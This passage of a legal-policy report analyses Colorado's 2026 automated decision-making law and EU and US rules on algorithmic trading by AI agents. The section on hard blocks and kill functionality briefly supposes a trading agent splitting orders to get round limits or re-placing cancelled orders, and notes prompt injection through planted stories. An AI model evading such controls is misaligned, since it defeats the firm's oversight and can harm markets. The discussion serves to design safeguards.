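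Two states use broader wording. According to the Washington Legal Foundation, Illinois has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, and its definition of AI expressly includes generative AI. Connecticut's rules on hiring tools, which take effect in October 2027, draw on New York's law but cover any output that is "a substantial factor used to materially influence" an employment decision. Under that wording, a score worth 30% could count even if two other criteria were worth 35% each. However, Connecticut requires only notices, not bias audits, so applicants would learn that an employer had used the tool but not how it had treated different groups.

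## Colorado's automated decision-making technology

Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers hiring software, as New York City's does, but also software that helps decide who gets a home, a loan, insurance, health care, a place in education or public benefits. It applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. The law regulates "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT), and its duties depend on whether the technology's output "materially influences" a decision.

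Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026). The bill replaces the Colorado AI Act of 2024, SB 24-205, which the legal blog Byte Back (2026) calls the first comprehensive state AI law in the US. The 2024 Act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but Colorado never implemented it.

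### What each law regulates

SB 24-205 regulated the "high-risk artificial intelligence system", meaning an AI system that made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in making one. The threshold was lower than the word "substantial" suggests. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* explains that a factor qualified if it assisted in making the decision and could alter the outcome.

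Under the 2026 Act, software can be an ADMT without being AI. An ADMT processes personal data and uses computation to generate output that someone uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The output can be a prediction, recommendation, classification, ranking, score or "other information". A program that only executes rules written by staff can therefore qualify. The 2024 Act would probably have excluded such a program, because that Act's definition of an AI system required inference, as the EU's does.

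The 2024 Act covered some systems that the new one doesn't. For example, an AI system that set rents from market prices alone could have fallen under the old Act because it affected the cost of housing, but it isn't an ADMT under the new Act because it processes no personal data. The old Act also covered output that was capable of changing a decision, whereas the new one requires an effect on the outcome. The new Act no longer covers decisions about access to legal services.

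### "Covered" technology and material influence

Much office software could meet the definition of an ADMT, since it generates information that helps someone make decisions about people. The Act's duties apply only to "covered ADMT", which materially influences a consequential decision. The same program can therefore be covered at one company and not at another.

An output materially influences a decision if it meets two conditions:

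1. It is a "non-de minimis factor" in making the decision, which in ordinary legal usage means more than a trifling one.
2. It "affects the outcome", for example by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending or classifying, or by "otherwise meaningfully altering" how someone makes the decision.

Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count. A recruiter might give a score real weight and then find that the applicant lacks a licence the job legally requires. The score probably meets the first condition but not the second, because the recruiter would have rejected the applicant anyway. A score that determines which 50 of 500 applications the recruiter opens meets both conditions, even if the recruiter never looks at it again.

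A consequential decision is a "decision, determination, or action" about a consumer's access to, eligibility for, selection for, or pay in one of the seven areas. Consumers include employees and job applicants. Individually set prices and terms also count if they are likely to materially limit someone's access.

The word "action" makes the definition easier to apply to agents. When a hiring agent closes a file, it takes an action relating to selection, so an investigator doesn't need to find a recorded decision behind it. The definition of an ADMT includes output used to "make" a decision. This conflicts with an objection an employer could raise, that an output can't be a "factor" in a decision if it is the whole decision. Accepting that objection would exempt the most automated systems. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational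 Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) also covers technology that is the "sole basis" for a decision, such as how large a deposit a tenant must pay.

### How much influence is enough

The Act lets the Attorney General clarify "materially influence" through presumptions and examples. In August the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) put forward two possible standards. Under the first, a factor is de minimis only if its impact is "trifling, trivial, or incidental", regardless of how much other factors count. Under the second, a factor is de minimis if it is not a "substantial factor", as may happen when independent factors played a "significantly larger role".

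The two standards could treat the same hiring process differently. If a score is worth 30% and two other criteria are worth 35% each, the first standard clearly covers the score. Under the second, the employer could argue that the other criteria, worth 70% together, played a significantly larger role. A score with equal weight would probably still count. In one example from the August draft rules, an employer gives an automated score the same weight as its interviewers' scores and has to explain this to a rejected candidate. New York City's weighting test would not cover an even split.

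Businesses wanted a higher threshold. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, argued that "non-de minimis" was a much lower bar than California's test. Crenshaw (2026) reports in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a submission for the US Chamber of Commerce, that the Department chose the second standard in an interim draft on 6 October. The draft brought back the phrase "substantial factor" with a stricter meaning than in 2024. A consumer group could reasonably argue that the legislature wrote "de minimis" to exclude only trivial cases.

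Both standards presumed material influence if the output concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed the output or saw only what it had screened, and the decision was consistent with the output. Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer who independently agrees with the software triggers the presumption. This is true, but the presumption only determines who must produce evidence. A rejected applicant can't see the recruiter's notes, whereas the employer can show that the recruiter studied other substantial information and had the authority and knowledge to decide.

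Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, that the Attorney General adopted the final rules on 19 November. Rule 6.2, as Staney quotes it, presumes that an output such as a rank or recommendation influenced the decision if it was "reviewed by the Deployer before or during the decision-making process". To rebut the presumption, an employer needs evidence of what else the reviewer looked at, how much time they had and whether they could disagree. The presumption matters less for an agent that closes files without review, because its output determines the outcome.

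### Summaries, drafts and routing

Several exclusions describe tasks that agents commonly perform. The definition of an ADMT leaves out a tool that an individual uses solely to organise, summarise, translate, draft, route or present information "for human review of administrative processing". On the literal wording, it isn't obvious that a recruiter who reads a job application is reviewing administrative processing. *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, by the law firm Davis Polk, paraphrases the phrase as human review "or" administrative processing, which makes more sense and covers more tools.

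The word "solely" is the main obstacle to an agent qualifying for the exclusion. The general office agent probably qualifies if it only condenses 60 tenancy applications into a page each, but it no longer qualifies if the landlord also tells it to put the best applicants first, because that produces a ranking.

A summary can also be covered without ranking anyone. A second exclusion, from the definition of a consequential decision, applies to summaries only if the system doesn't produce a score, recommendation or "other inference" that materially influences the outcome. The August draft rules defined "other inference" as any opinion, characterisation or non-objective conclusion. A summary that lists the dates of an applicant's last three jobs would be excluded, but one that calls the applicant unreliable could be covered if the recruiter relied on it.

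Routing raises a similar problem. An agent that sends engineering applications to one recruiter and sales applications to another is only distributing work, but one that sends strong applications to a recruiter and the rest to a folder that nobody opens is selecting applicants. SIFMA (2026), which represents the securities industry, asked the Department to recognise that automatically picking out cases for human review does not materially influence a decision. That is reasonable if a person properly reviews every case the software picks out. Extending the same argument to software that decides which cases nobody reviews would leave a large gap in the rules.

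### Conversational technology

The Act also excludes technology that communicates with consumers in natural language to provide information, make recommendations, answer questions or generate other content. The exclusion applies only if nobody contracts, advertises, markets, configures or intends the technology for use in a consequential decision, and if an acceptable use policy forbids using its content in one.

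A letting agency's chatbot that answers questions about parking could meet both conditions and could still fall under Colorado's separate Chatbot Safety Act. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, that Act requires operators to disclose that users are interacting with AI.

This exclusion suits a chatbot better than an agent. If the letting agency connects its chatbot to a calendar and lets it refuse viewings to people with low incomes, the chatbot does more than provide information, and the agency has configured it for use in a decision about housing. A use policy that forbids such decisions would not preserve the exclusion, because the Act requires both conditions.

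### Scheduling, triage and selection

Colorado excludes routine scheduling, customer service triage, workflow management and communicating decisions only if they don't materially influence eligibility, selection, pay, pricing or access. A bank's agent that sorts callers by topic is doing triage, but if it decides which loan applicants get a call back, then even if the bank calls this triage, it affects access to credit.

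The hiring agent moves in and out of these exclusions during a single run:

| What the hiring agent does | Is it covered? |
|---|---|
| Searches the web for candidates | Unclear, because the Act excludes "search" |
| Finds interview times for 20 people the recruiter chose | No, this is routine scheduling |
| Chooses which 20 of 60 applicants get interviews | Yes, this is selection |
| Sends a rejection after the recruiter has decided | No, this is communication of a decision |
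| Closes an applicant's file on its own judgement | Yes, this is an action affecting selection |

The agent's calendar may contain 20 interviews in both the second and third cases, so an investigator would have to find out who chose the candidates. The agent could also move from scheduling to selecting without a new instruction. Suppose a recruiter approves 30 people but leaves only 20 free slots. If the agent fills the slots with the strongest candidates, it is selecting. If it fills them in order of reply, the employer has a better claim that the agent is scheduling, although ten approved people still don't get an interview.

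"Search" appears in the Act beside advertising, product recommendations and content moderation, which suggests that legislators were thinking of online services rather than recruitment. But if a court applied the word to candidate searches, people the agent found and passed over would have no right to an explanation. New York City's law has a similar gap, because its audits leave out people who never apply.

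### The office agent's maker and the landlord

The landlord's use of the general office agent is easier to classify in Colorado than in the EU, because leasing homes is one of the seven areas. The exclusion for conversational technology doesn't apply, because the landlord has configured the agent to choose tenants. The landlord's size doesn't matter either, because Colorado has no minimum size for a covered organisation, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC*. California, by contrast, exempts many smaller businesses.

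The agent's maker can avoid the duties that fall on the landlord. A developer must supply documentation only for ADMT that it presents as suitable for consequential decisions, whether in its contracts or through marketing, configuration, licensing and similar means. The maker sells its agent for desk work and never mentions housing. If it learns what the landlord is doing, its duties still depend on whether that use is consistent with the intended and contracted uses.

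The maker could face an argument that "any desk work" includes choosing tenants. But the Colorado statute has no equivalent of the European Commission's draft approach to foreseeable uses, so a maker that does not mention sensitive uses has a stronger defence in Colorado than in the EU.

The landlord doesn't become the agent's developer by repurposing it. A person who intentionally and substantially modifies an ADMT can become a developer, but the Act exempts anyone who develops and uses one for internal purposes without making it available to others. The landlord therefore avoids the conformity assessment that an EU customer might face, but may lack the information needed to fulfil Colorado's lighter duties.

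For example, the landlord must explain the agent's role to a rejected applicant, even if the maker has supplied no documentation. Under the Act, a deployer must disclose details such as the version number and data sources only if the developer has provided them. The August draft rules were stricter about the explanation, treating a deployer as noncompliant if it couldn't explain how the technology influenced a decision. Under that rule, a landlord who couldn't reconstruct the agent's choices would have to stop using it to select tenants.

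Agents built on other companies' models create another gap in the documentation. The August draft required a "midstream developer", such as a company that builds and sells an application using someone else's language model, to obtain the original developer's documents and pass them on. However, the Act doesn't treat a component's supplier as a developer if another company builds it into covered ADMT without the supplier's actual knowledge. The company that made a general model may therefore have no such documents to pass on.

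The Act also divides responsibility in discrimination cases according to relative fault. A developer is liable under these provisions only if the deployer used the product in one of the listed ways, such as how the developer intended, marketed or configured it to be used. A tenant who proved that the office agent discriminated would therefore probably have a claim against the landlord but not against the agent's developer.

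### The other test systems

Colorado's law covers the résumé scorer if its ranking materially influences who gets an interview. It does not cover the trading agent, because the agent neither processes personal data for a decision about an individual nor affects anyone's access to a service.

The benefits rule engine fits the technical definition because it processes claimants' data and generates refusals. Public benefits are also one of the seven areas. But the Act defines a deployer as "a person doing business in Colorado", which may not include a public office. A private contractor that ran the engine for the office would fit that definition more easily.

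Crenshaw asked the Department to confirm that threshold checks and "if-then" rules fall outside the law because they exercise no discretion. The August draft suggested that the law does cover them. In one example, an organisation that helps people buy homes has to send an explanation to an applicant it rejects because software finds that the applicant's income exceeds $75,000. The draft's approach fits the statute better, because the Act requires computation but doesn't require the technology to exercise discretion.

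If the benefits office added a trained model to flag suspicious claims, the model might fall outside the Act, which excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology. Colorado could therefore cover the rule engine but not the model, while the EU AI Act would probably do the opposite.

### What coverage brings

A deployer of covered ADMT has duties before and after a decision:

- **Before using it**, the deployer must give people clear notice. A prominent public notice is enough if they can easily find it when they deal with the deployer.
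- **Within 30 days of an adverse outcome**, the deployer must describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language, and explain the person's rights.
- **On request**, the deployer must provide further details about the technology and the data used.
- **On request**, the deployer must also explain how to correct factual errors in that data, and offer human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

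The right to correct errors does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. An applicant could correct a wrong employment date but not demand a higher ranking. The deployer might still change the ranking after a human review.

The Act sets fairly demanding conditions for that review. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, consider the available relevant primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. The phrase "commercially reasonable," which the Act doesn't define, could weaken the right considerably. If a hiring agent rejected 1,700 applicants and all of them asked for a review, the reviews would take about 142 hours at five minutes each. An employer might call this commercially unreasonable, even though it chose to let the agent reject that many people without a person looking at their applications.

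Developers must describe the product's intended uses, training data and known limitations, and tell deployers about material updates. Both developers and deployers must keep compliance records for at least three years. Insurers that comply with Colorado's separate law on algorithms need not meet these requirements for their insurance business, and most health-care organisations subject to the federal privacy law HIPAA are exempt except in employment matters.

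### What the repeal removed

The 2024 Act required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. According to Davis Polk, the legislature removed that duty, along with the requirements for risk-management programmes and impact assessments, in which a deployer examines a system's likely effects. Under the new Act, an employer could send every required notice about a tool that selected women at half the rate of men without having to check for the disparity.

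Supporters of the replacement can reply that discrimination remains illegal under existing law. The new Act confirms that using an ADMT is no defence, and generally voids contracts that protect a developer or deployer from liability for its own discriminatory conduct. Notices also give people information they need to use existing rights, and deployers do not have to write assessments that rejected applicants might never see. The definition also covers ordinary rule-based software, which is a gain.

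The main weakness of notices is that each describes only one person's case. A rejected applicant can learn why an agent rejected them, but not whether it rejected women twice as often as men. Finding that out requires comparing outcomes across applicants, and the repeal removed the duties most likely to make a company do so. The loss is especially serious for agents because their failures may appear only across many actions.

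Enforcement may not fill this gap. Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act's disclosure requirements and consumer rights, and the Act creates no new right for individuals to sue. Until 2030, the Attorney General must generally give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, unless the violation can't be corrected or the company acted knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the Department $46,190 for the 2026–27 financial year, assuming the work would take less than half of one full-time employee's time.

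EPIC, a US privacy organisation, joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in calling for stronger rules. EPIC's counsel Kara Williams testified at the public hearing on 26 October. Stronger rules could make notices more useful and human review more thorough, but they probably couldn't restore the impact assessments, because the legislature removed the underlying duty from the statute.

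At the hearing, technology, banking and other business groups pressed for changes in the opposite direction. They objected to possible conflicts with existing laws and to the short time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Crenshaw asked for at least 12 months to comply after publication of the final rules. The Department had instead said that the Attorney General would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjusted. Crenshaw considered this too vague to plan around.

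### The rules and the xAI lawsuit

The Act required the Attorney General to adopt rules on explanations and consumer rights by 1 January 2027. The Attorney General adopted them on 19 November, which met the deadline but left businesses only about six weeks before the Act takes effect.

The AI company xAI sued in April 2026 to challenge the 2024 Act. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that the case was continuing in October and that enforcement was suspended. This is weak evidence that the new duties under the 2026 Act are on hold, because they do not begin until January. A suspension could have mattered for the 2024 Act, which is not formally repealed until 1 January.

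The repeal of the 2024 Act may leave xAI's original claims without a law to challenge. To block the 2026 Act, which drops several of the earlier duties, the company would probably have to show that the new provisions are unlawful. The new requirements are due to apply to deployers from 1 January unless a court intervenes.

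## What counts as algorithmic trading

The trading agent makes no decisions about people, so the laws on hiring tools and consequential decisions leave it out, but EU financial law covers it as algorithmic trading. Article 4(1)(39) of MiFID II, the EU's 2014 directive on financial markets, defines this as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders "with limited or no human intervention". Firms that trade this way must test their software, limit the orders it can send and be able to cancel all of them at once.

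The most detailed official interpretation is ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, published on 26 February 2026. It draws on a review of firms' controls that ESMA and national supervisors carried out in 2024, after a flash crash (a sudden, steep fall in prices) in Nordic markets in 2022. The briefing is not binding, but national supervisors will probably use it when they inspect firms.

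### Setting any part of an order

ESMA gives five examples of parameters: whether to initiate an order, its timing, its price, its quantity, and how to manage it after submission. Trading counts as algorithmic if a program sets even one of them. For example, if a trader decides to buy 10,000 shares at no more than €20 each and lets software choose when to buy, this is algorithmic trading.

The definition of algorithmic trading doesn't depend on the technique. Ten lines of code that sell a share when its price falls below a fixed level meet it, just as a neural network does. That code would probably fall outside the EU AI Act, like the benefits rule engine, because people wrote every rule.

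ESMA also lists activities that count if a firm automates them. They include:

- generating orders from market signals or a portfolio strategy;
- choosing how to execute an order, such as aggressively or passively;
- analysing market data to determine whether and how to trade;
- deciding to rebalance a portfolio;
- changing trading behaviour when a risk limit is close;
- choosing which asset or venue to trade on grounds of cost or speed.

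An agent could do several of these before any order exists, so a firm can't tell from the last step alone whether its agent is covered.

MiFID II's definition of algorithmic trading has narrow exclusions. It leaves out systems that a firm uses only to route orders to trading venues, to process orders without setting any parameter, to confirm orders, or to handle trades after execution. A router that forwards an order unchanged is therefore excluded, but the definition covers a "smart" router that also decides the order's size, as well as software that moves the unfilled part of an order from one venue to another as prices change.

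ESMA's *Algorithmic trading* (2017), a published answer to a question about the directive, also excludes software that only informs a trader of an opportunity, "provided that the execution is not algorithmic". That condition greatly narrows the exclusion, because ESMA now regards professional trading without algorithms as exceptional. A trader who acts on a tip by giving the order to a program that splits it into smaller ones is trading algorithmically, wherever the tip came from. The 2026 briefing also counts machine-learning strategies as algorithmic trading if they influence how another algorithm sets its parameters, even if they execute nothing themselves.

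### Why a trader's approval makes no difference

ESMA treats trading as algorithmic even when a trader approves every order, because an algorithm still determined the order's parameters. A firm could object that the directive refers to limited or no human intervention, and that approving an order is an intervention. On ESMA's reading, though, trading falls outside the definition only if people determine all of the parameters.

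This reading gives the directive's words about human intervention little effect, but a separate EU regulation from 2017 supports it. The UK kept the relevant article in its own law, and Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading* reproduces the wording. A system counts as having no or limited human intervention if it makes decisions "at any of the stages" of initiating, generating, routing or executing orders. A system that makes decisions at one stage therefore meets this test even if people do careful work at another.

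Article 18 also says that the system makes these decisions "according to pre-determined parameters". A firm could argue that this doesn't describe a language model, since nobody fixes in advance how the model gets from a news story to a price. The argument doesn't help a firm whose agent trades alone, because that involves no human intervention on any reading. The argument is stronger where a trader approves each order, since ESMA's view of approval draws support from Article 18. Even then, a supervisor could reply that the firm set the agent's instructions, list of permitted shares and limits in advance.

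ESMA treats human approval in the opposite way to the GDPR, under which a thorough human review can take a decision outside Article 22. The difference follows from what each law protects. An applicant may benefit if someone reads the file properly, but a trader's click does not protect the market in the same way, because an order for 10 million shares instead of 10,000 does the same damage whether or not a trader approved it. ESMA's approach also means that supervisors don't have to work out how carefully the trader was reading.

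### Three versions of the trading agent

Suppose an agent tells a trader that a chipmaker's shares look cheap after a bad headline, and the trader decides whether to buy, how many and at what price, then executes the order by hand. This agent only flags opportunities, so it is outside the definition. The case is less clear if the message reads "buy 5,000 at €19.80" and the trader copies both figures into the order form. ESMA does not discuss copying, but a trader who retypes the agent's numbers has hardly determined them. A firm that wants to stay outside the definition would be wise to keep prices and quantities out of the agent's messages.

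ESMA still expects firms outside the definition to have checks against erroneous orders, such as maximum order sizes, under the general rules on how investment firms organise themselves.

In its original version, the agent proposes a price and a quantity and the trader clicks to approve. This is algorithmic trading, but the firm's duties can depend on how the order reaches the market. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016), a technical standard known as RTS 6, sets out these duties. Its recitals exclude from testing "pure investment decision algorithms", meaning those whose orders people execute by non-automated means. The agent might qualify for this exclusion if the trader approved a proposal and then telephoned a broker, but it probably doesn't if the click sends the order electronically. The exclusion covers only testing, so the firm would still have other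 duties under RTS 6.

An agent that trades on its own clearly counts as algorithmic trading. It probably would not fall into the stricter category of high-frequency trading, which requires both infrastructure built for speed and very large numbers of messages. A language model that spends several seconds reading a news story is too slow to qualify.

### Who is responsible for a private investor's agent

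A private investor might connect the general office agent to a brokerage account and tell it to invest €5,000. The agent would choose the shares and the amounts, so its trading would fit the definition even though its maker never mentioned investing. But the duties in MiFID II wouldn't apply to the investor, because they fall only on investment firms, which provide investment services or trade professionally, and on members of trading venues.

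ESMA's reading suggests that the broker is responsible when a private customer's algorithm trades through it. If an algorithm run by one market participant initiates an order and another firm executes it, ESMA treats the executing firm as engaged in algorithmic trading. If only one of the two is an investment firm, that firm is responsible for complying with RTS 6. ESMA's example is an algorithm supplied by a company outside the EU, so applying the same reasoning to a private customer is an inference, but otherwise nobody would have these duties.

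The position is clearer if the broker provides direct electronic access, which lets a client send orders straight to a trading venue under the broker's trading code. The broker must check every order against limits that only the broker can change. If the client is not an investment firm, the broker alone is responsible for the client's compliance.

When an agent uses a browser to place orders on a broker's website, the orders look like the customer's own. RTS 6 requires a firm to know which client is responsible for each order, but the firm can't tell from the client's name whether software chose the price. ESMA does not require the full set of limits for non-algorithmic orders, so a broker that mistakes an agent for a person might apply weaker ones.

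A professional firm that buys a trading agent remains fully responsible for it, and ESMA expects the firm to be able to suspend the agent without the supplier's consent. The company that made the underlying language model has no duties under RTS 6 unless it is itself an investment firm, though its customers may ask for information and guarantees in the contract.

The rules also fit some professionals imperfectly. According to the law firm CMS's commentary, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, many buy-side firms, which invest money rather than make markets, have neither a direct connection to trading venues nor direct electronic access. Several of the controls are designed for firms that can see and stop orders on their way to a venue.

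### Testing, limits and the power to stop

RTS 6 requires a firm to test its trading software away from live markets. The firm must make sure the software doesn't behave in unintended ways, keeps working in stressed markets and can be switched off when necessary. Someone chosen by senior management must authorise its use. Before the software goes live, the firm must also set limits on the number of instruments it trades, the venues it uses, and the price, value and number of its orders.

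The firm has to test again after a material change. ESMA's examples include determining price in a new way, moving into another asset class, changing data supplier and retraining a machine-learning component.

Once a year, the firm must also stress test its systems at twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. This requirement was designed for fast, busy software. The trading agent might propose only 20 orders a day and would pass easily. Its most likely serious error is misreading an unusual headline, which doubling the traffic wouldn't reveal, so the firm would have to look for that weakness in its other tests.

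Several automatic limits apply to each order before it reaches a venue. Price collars block orders outside a set price range, and other limits cap order value, order size and the number of messages. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must disable itself until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

ESMA calls limits that stop an order "hard blocks" and says that traders must not be able to get round them by changing the settings or splitting an order. If the limit is €2 million, a trader can't turn a blocked €3 million order into three orders of €1 million. This rule is useful for agents, since an agent told to complete a purchase might respond to an error message by trying smaller amounts. The firm can still submit a blocked order in exceptional circumstances, but its risk managers must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it. ESMA also recommends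 "soft blocks", which are warnings at a lower threshold that the trader may override.

The firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, which is called kill functionality. ESMA (2017) describes it as essential where "an algorithm is not behaving as expected". Cancelling orders may not be enough with an agent, which could detect the cancellation and place the orders again. The firm would also need to stop the agent, and RTS 6 separately requires the firm to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorder in the market.

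Staff must monitor algorithmic trading in real time, with alerts that appear within five seconds of a problem. Every year the firm reviews its algorithms, controls and overall compliance. The risk management function writes a report, which senior management must approve. RTS 6 doesn't mention AI, but ESMA wants national supervisors to check how firms take AI into account in the annual review. The law firm Macfarlanes suggests in *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* that firms in the UK, which has similar rules, may also find ESMA's briefing helpful.

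None of these controls comes from the AI Act. ESMA confirms that AI-based algorithmic trading is not currently a high-risk use, although the list of such uses is reviewed annually. The trading agent's most demanding rules therefore come from a financial directive that does not mention AI. These rules suit agents better than the Act's high-risk requirements in one respect, because they require a check before every action that could cause harm.

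### Whether a language model is "testable and controllable"

ESMA says that algorithms must be "testable and controllable". An agent built on a language model is easier to control than to test, because a program outside the model can block an order above €2 million regardless of how the model arrived at it. ESMA expects firms to take account of trading signals from "non-deterministic technologies", including generative AI, when they set their limits. It describes an arrangement in which advanced AI produces the signals and a traditional algorithm turns them into orders, so that a conventional program still controls what reaches the market.

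Testing is harder, partly because a language model may respond to the same story in different ways. Suppose one headline leads the agent to propose a wildly wrong order once in every 1,000 runs. If the firm tests that headline 100 times, it has a 90% chance of missing the error. For that headline alone, it would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the error.

Past news is a poor substitute for new headlines in testing, because a model may have learned from its training data how a company's shares moved after a particular announcement. If so, a good result shows memory rather than judgement. The firm would need stories published after the model was trained, and there may be few of them.

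Because the agent relies on text, someone could also manipulate it by planting a false story or by hiding instructions in a web page, a technique known as prompt injection. Foster and Sherman (2026), two members of the US Congress, wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about trading agents and asked whether the agency had assessed this risk. They said that generative AI's output could be "unpredictable, difficult to reproduce, and difficult to audit".

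ESMA also expects a firm to be able to tell its trading strategies apart, so that supervisors can trace disorderly trading to the strategy that caused it. Each strategy needs a defined objective, such as making a market in one share. An agent told to make money from the news might trade on a takeover rumour in the morning and on a price difference between two exchanges in the afternoon. The firm could report this as one vague strategy or as many that nobody designed, but ESMA warns against lumping strategies together and against splitting them too finely. One solution is to let the agent choose only from strategies the firm has tested separately, though this gives up much of the flexibility that makes an agent attractive.

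A firm can probably meet ESMA's expectations if it uses a language model to supply signals to a conventional program with hard limits. It probably could not do so with a model that decides everything from an open-ended instruction. The firm could limit the losses, but it would struggle to show that the agent "does not behave in an unintended manner", because it never specified the intended behaviour precisely enough to test.

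### Small changes that add up

ESMA warns that a series of minor recalibrations can accumulate into a material change that nobody has tested. If each adjustment increases the average order by 2%, a firm might reasonably consider every one too small to test, but after 20 adjustments the average order is 49% larger.

An agent can change through edited instructions, a new language model or its own saved notes, which matters here as it does under the AI Act's rule on substantial modifications. ESMA lists changes that should prompt a firm to consider retesting, and an update to the language model is probably among them. The firm can consider retesting only if it knows about the update, so it could ask the supplier for notice.

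The agent's own notes are harder to fit under RTS 6, which requires a record of who made each material change to trading software and who approved it. When an agent adds to its own memory, no person makes or approves the change. The periodic check for cumulative change that Schnurr proposes under the AI Act would help here too. Comparing the agent with the last version the firm fully tested would reveal the 49% increase, which checking each adjustment separately would miss.

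### The SEC's rule on market access

The SEC, which regulates US securities markets, avoids most of these definitional questions. Its market access rule applies to any broker or dealer that can trade directly on an exchange or similar trading system, or lets customers do so through its access. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains that such a firm is legally responsible for all trading under its market identifier. This applies whether a person, a simple program or an AI agent produced the order.

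The SEC was reacting to "naked" access, in which customers sent unchecked orders to an exchange under a broker's identifier. It gave the example of a faulty algorithm that places 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, it would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

Brokers must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that appear erroneous. They must keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, with limited exceptions for other registered brokers. They must also review the controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify them. These requirements resemble the EU's system of hard blocks, but they apply without anyone having to decide whether an algorithm set the price.

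The weakness of such a broad rule is that the SEC's controls check orders, not the software that generates them, so it has no counterpart to the testing that RTS 6 requires before an algorithm goes live. An agent that steadily buys unsuitable shares in small amounts would pass every check on size and price. The responsible firm may also be remote from the customer. If a retail broker sends its orders to another firm, and only that second firm trades directly on an exchange, the rule applies to the second firm.

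### FINRA's registered designers and the CFTC's abandoned definition

FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, uses its definition of algorithmic trading to decide who must register. As the SEC described it when FINRA proposed the rule, an "algorithmic trading strategy" is automated software that creates orders or related messages, such as cancellations, or directs them to a market. The term doesn't cover a system that only forwards complete orders to a market. People at a brokerage who are primarily responsible for designing or significantly modifying such a strategy must register as securities traders, as must those who supervise this work day to day. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 16-21* (2016) gives examples, such as strategies that track an index, and adds that the list will evolve.

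According to the National Law Review, algorithms that only generate trading ideas fall outside the definition if they can't automatically generate and send orders. An agent that writes a complete order but waits for the trader to click before sending it is therefore harder to classify than it is in the EU.

| How the agent works | Algorithmic trading in the EU? | Algorithmic trading strategy under FINRA's rule? | Does the SEC's market access rule apply to the order? |
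|---|---|---|---|
| It flags an opportunity, and a trader sets and executes the order by hand | No | No | Yes |
| It proposes a price and quantity, and a trader clicks | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| It trades alone for a firm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It trades alone for a private investor | Yes, with the duties probably on the broker | Probably, but the investor need not register | Yes |

The registration rule is based on the assumption that somebody designed the strategy. When the agent runs on a language model, the obvious candidate for designer is the employee who writes its instructions, who may be a trader with no programming experience. Rewriting one paragraph of those instructions could change the agent's trading as much as new code would, so it could count as a significant modification. The engineers who trained the model would not have to register if they work for an AI company, because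 the rule covers only people associated with FINRA's member firms.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, proposed its own definition of algorithmic trading in a rule called Regulation AT. It withdrew the proposal in 2020 in favour of general principles. Principles are less likely to become outdated when trading software changes, but they give firms less guidance on what to do about a particular agent.

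### Agents in US retail accounts

US brokers have since begun to offer trading agents to the public. Robinhood launched its service on 27 May 2026, and Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reports that Public, SoFi and Coinbase introduced agent products between March and June. Robinhood customers connect an agent made by another company to a dedicated account. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists tools the agent can use to simulate, place and cancel orders. The agent can view the customer's other accounts but can't trade in them.

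Robinhood asks customers to approve each trade by default, according to Finder, which also reports about 200,000 accounts and more than $1.6 billion in trades. Under ESMA's reading, turning off approval would not affect whether this was algorithmic trading. The approval setting matters more under US law, where much depends on who made the decision.

Robinhood (2026) states that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit these AI agents" and that customers assume all risk for their agents' orders. Such terms may determine whether the broker or the customer bears a loss. They can't remove the broker's duties under the market access rule, because those duties depend on the broker's access to the market, not on its contract with the customer.

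Foster and Sherman, with five other Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, sent the SEC 13 questions about these services on 23 June and asked for answers by 31 July. They wanted to know whether a customer's choice of an outside agent reduces the broker's obligations, and when an agent's developer must register as a broker or investment adviser. FINRA has also asked firms for feedback on their use of agents (InvestmentNews, *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*).

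The letter also raises the possibility of herding. If thousands of customers use agents built on the same few models, one headline could lead all the agents to sell the same share. The price could collapse even if every order were small enough to pass its broker's limits. Neither the EU's definition nor the SEC's rule treats the agents as a group, although a broker that monitors all its customers' trading could notice part of the pattern.

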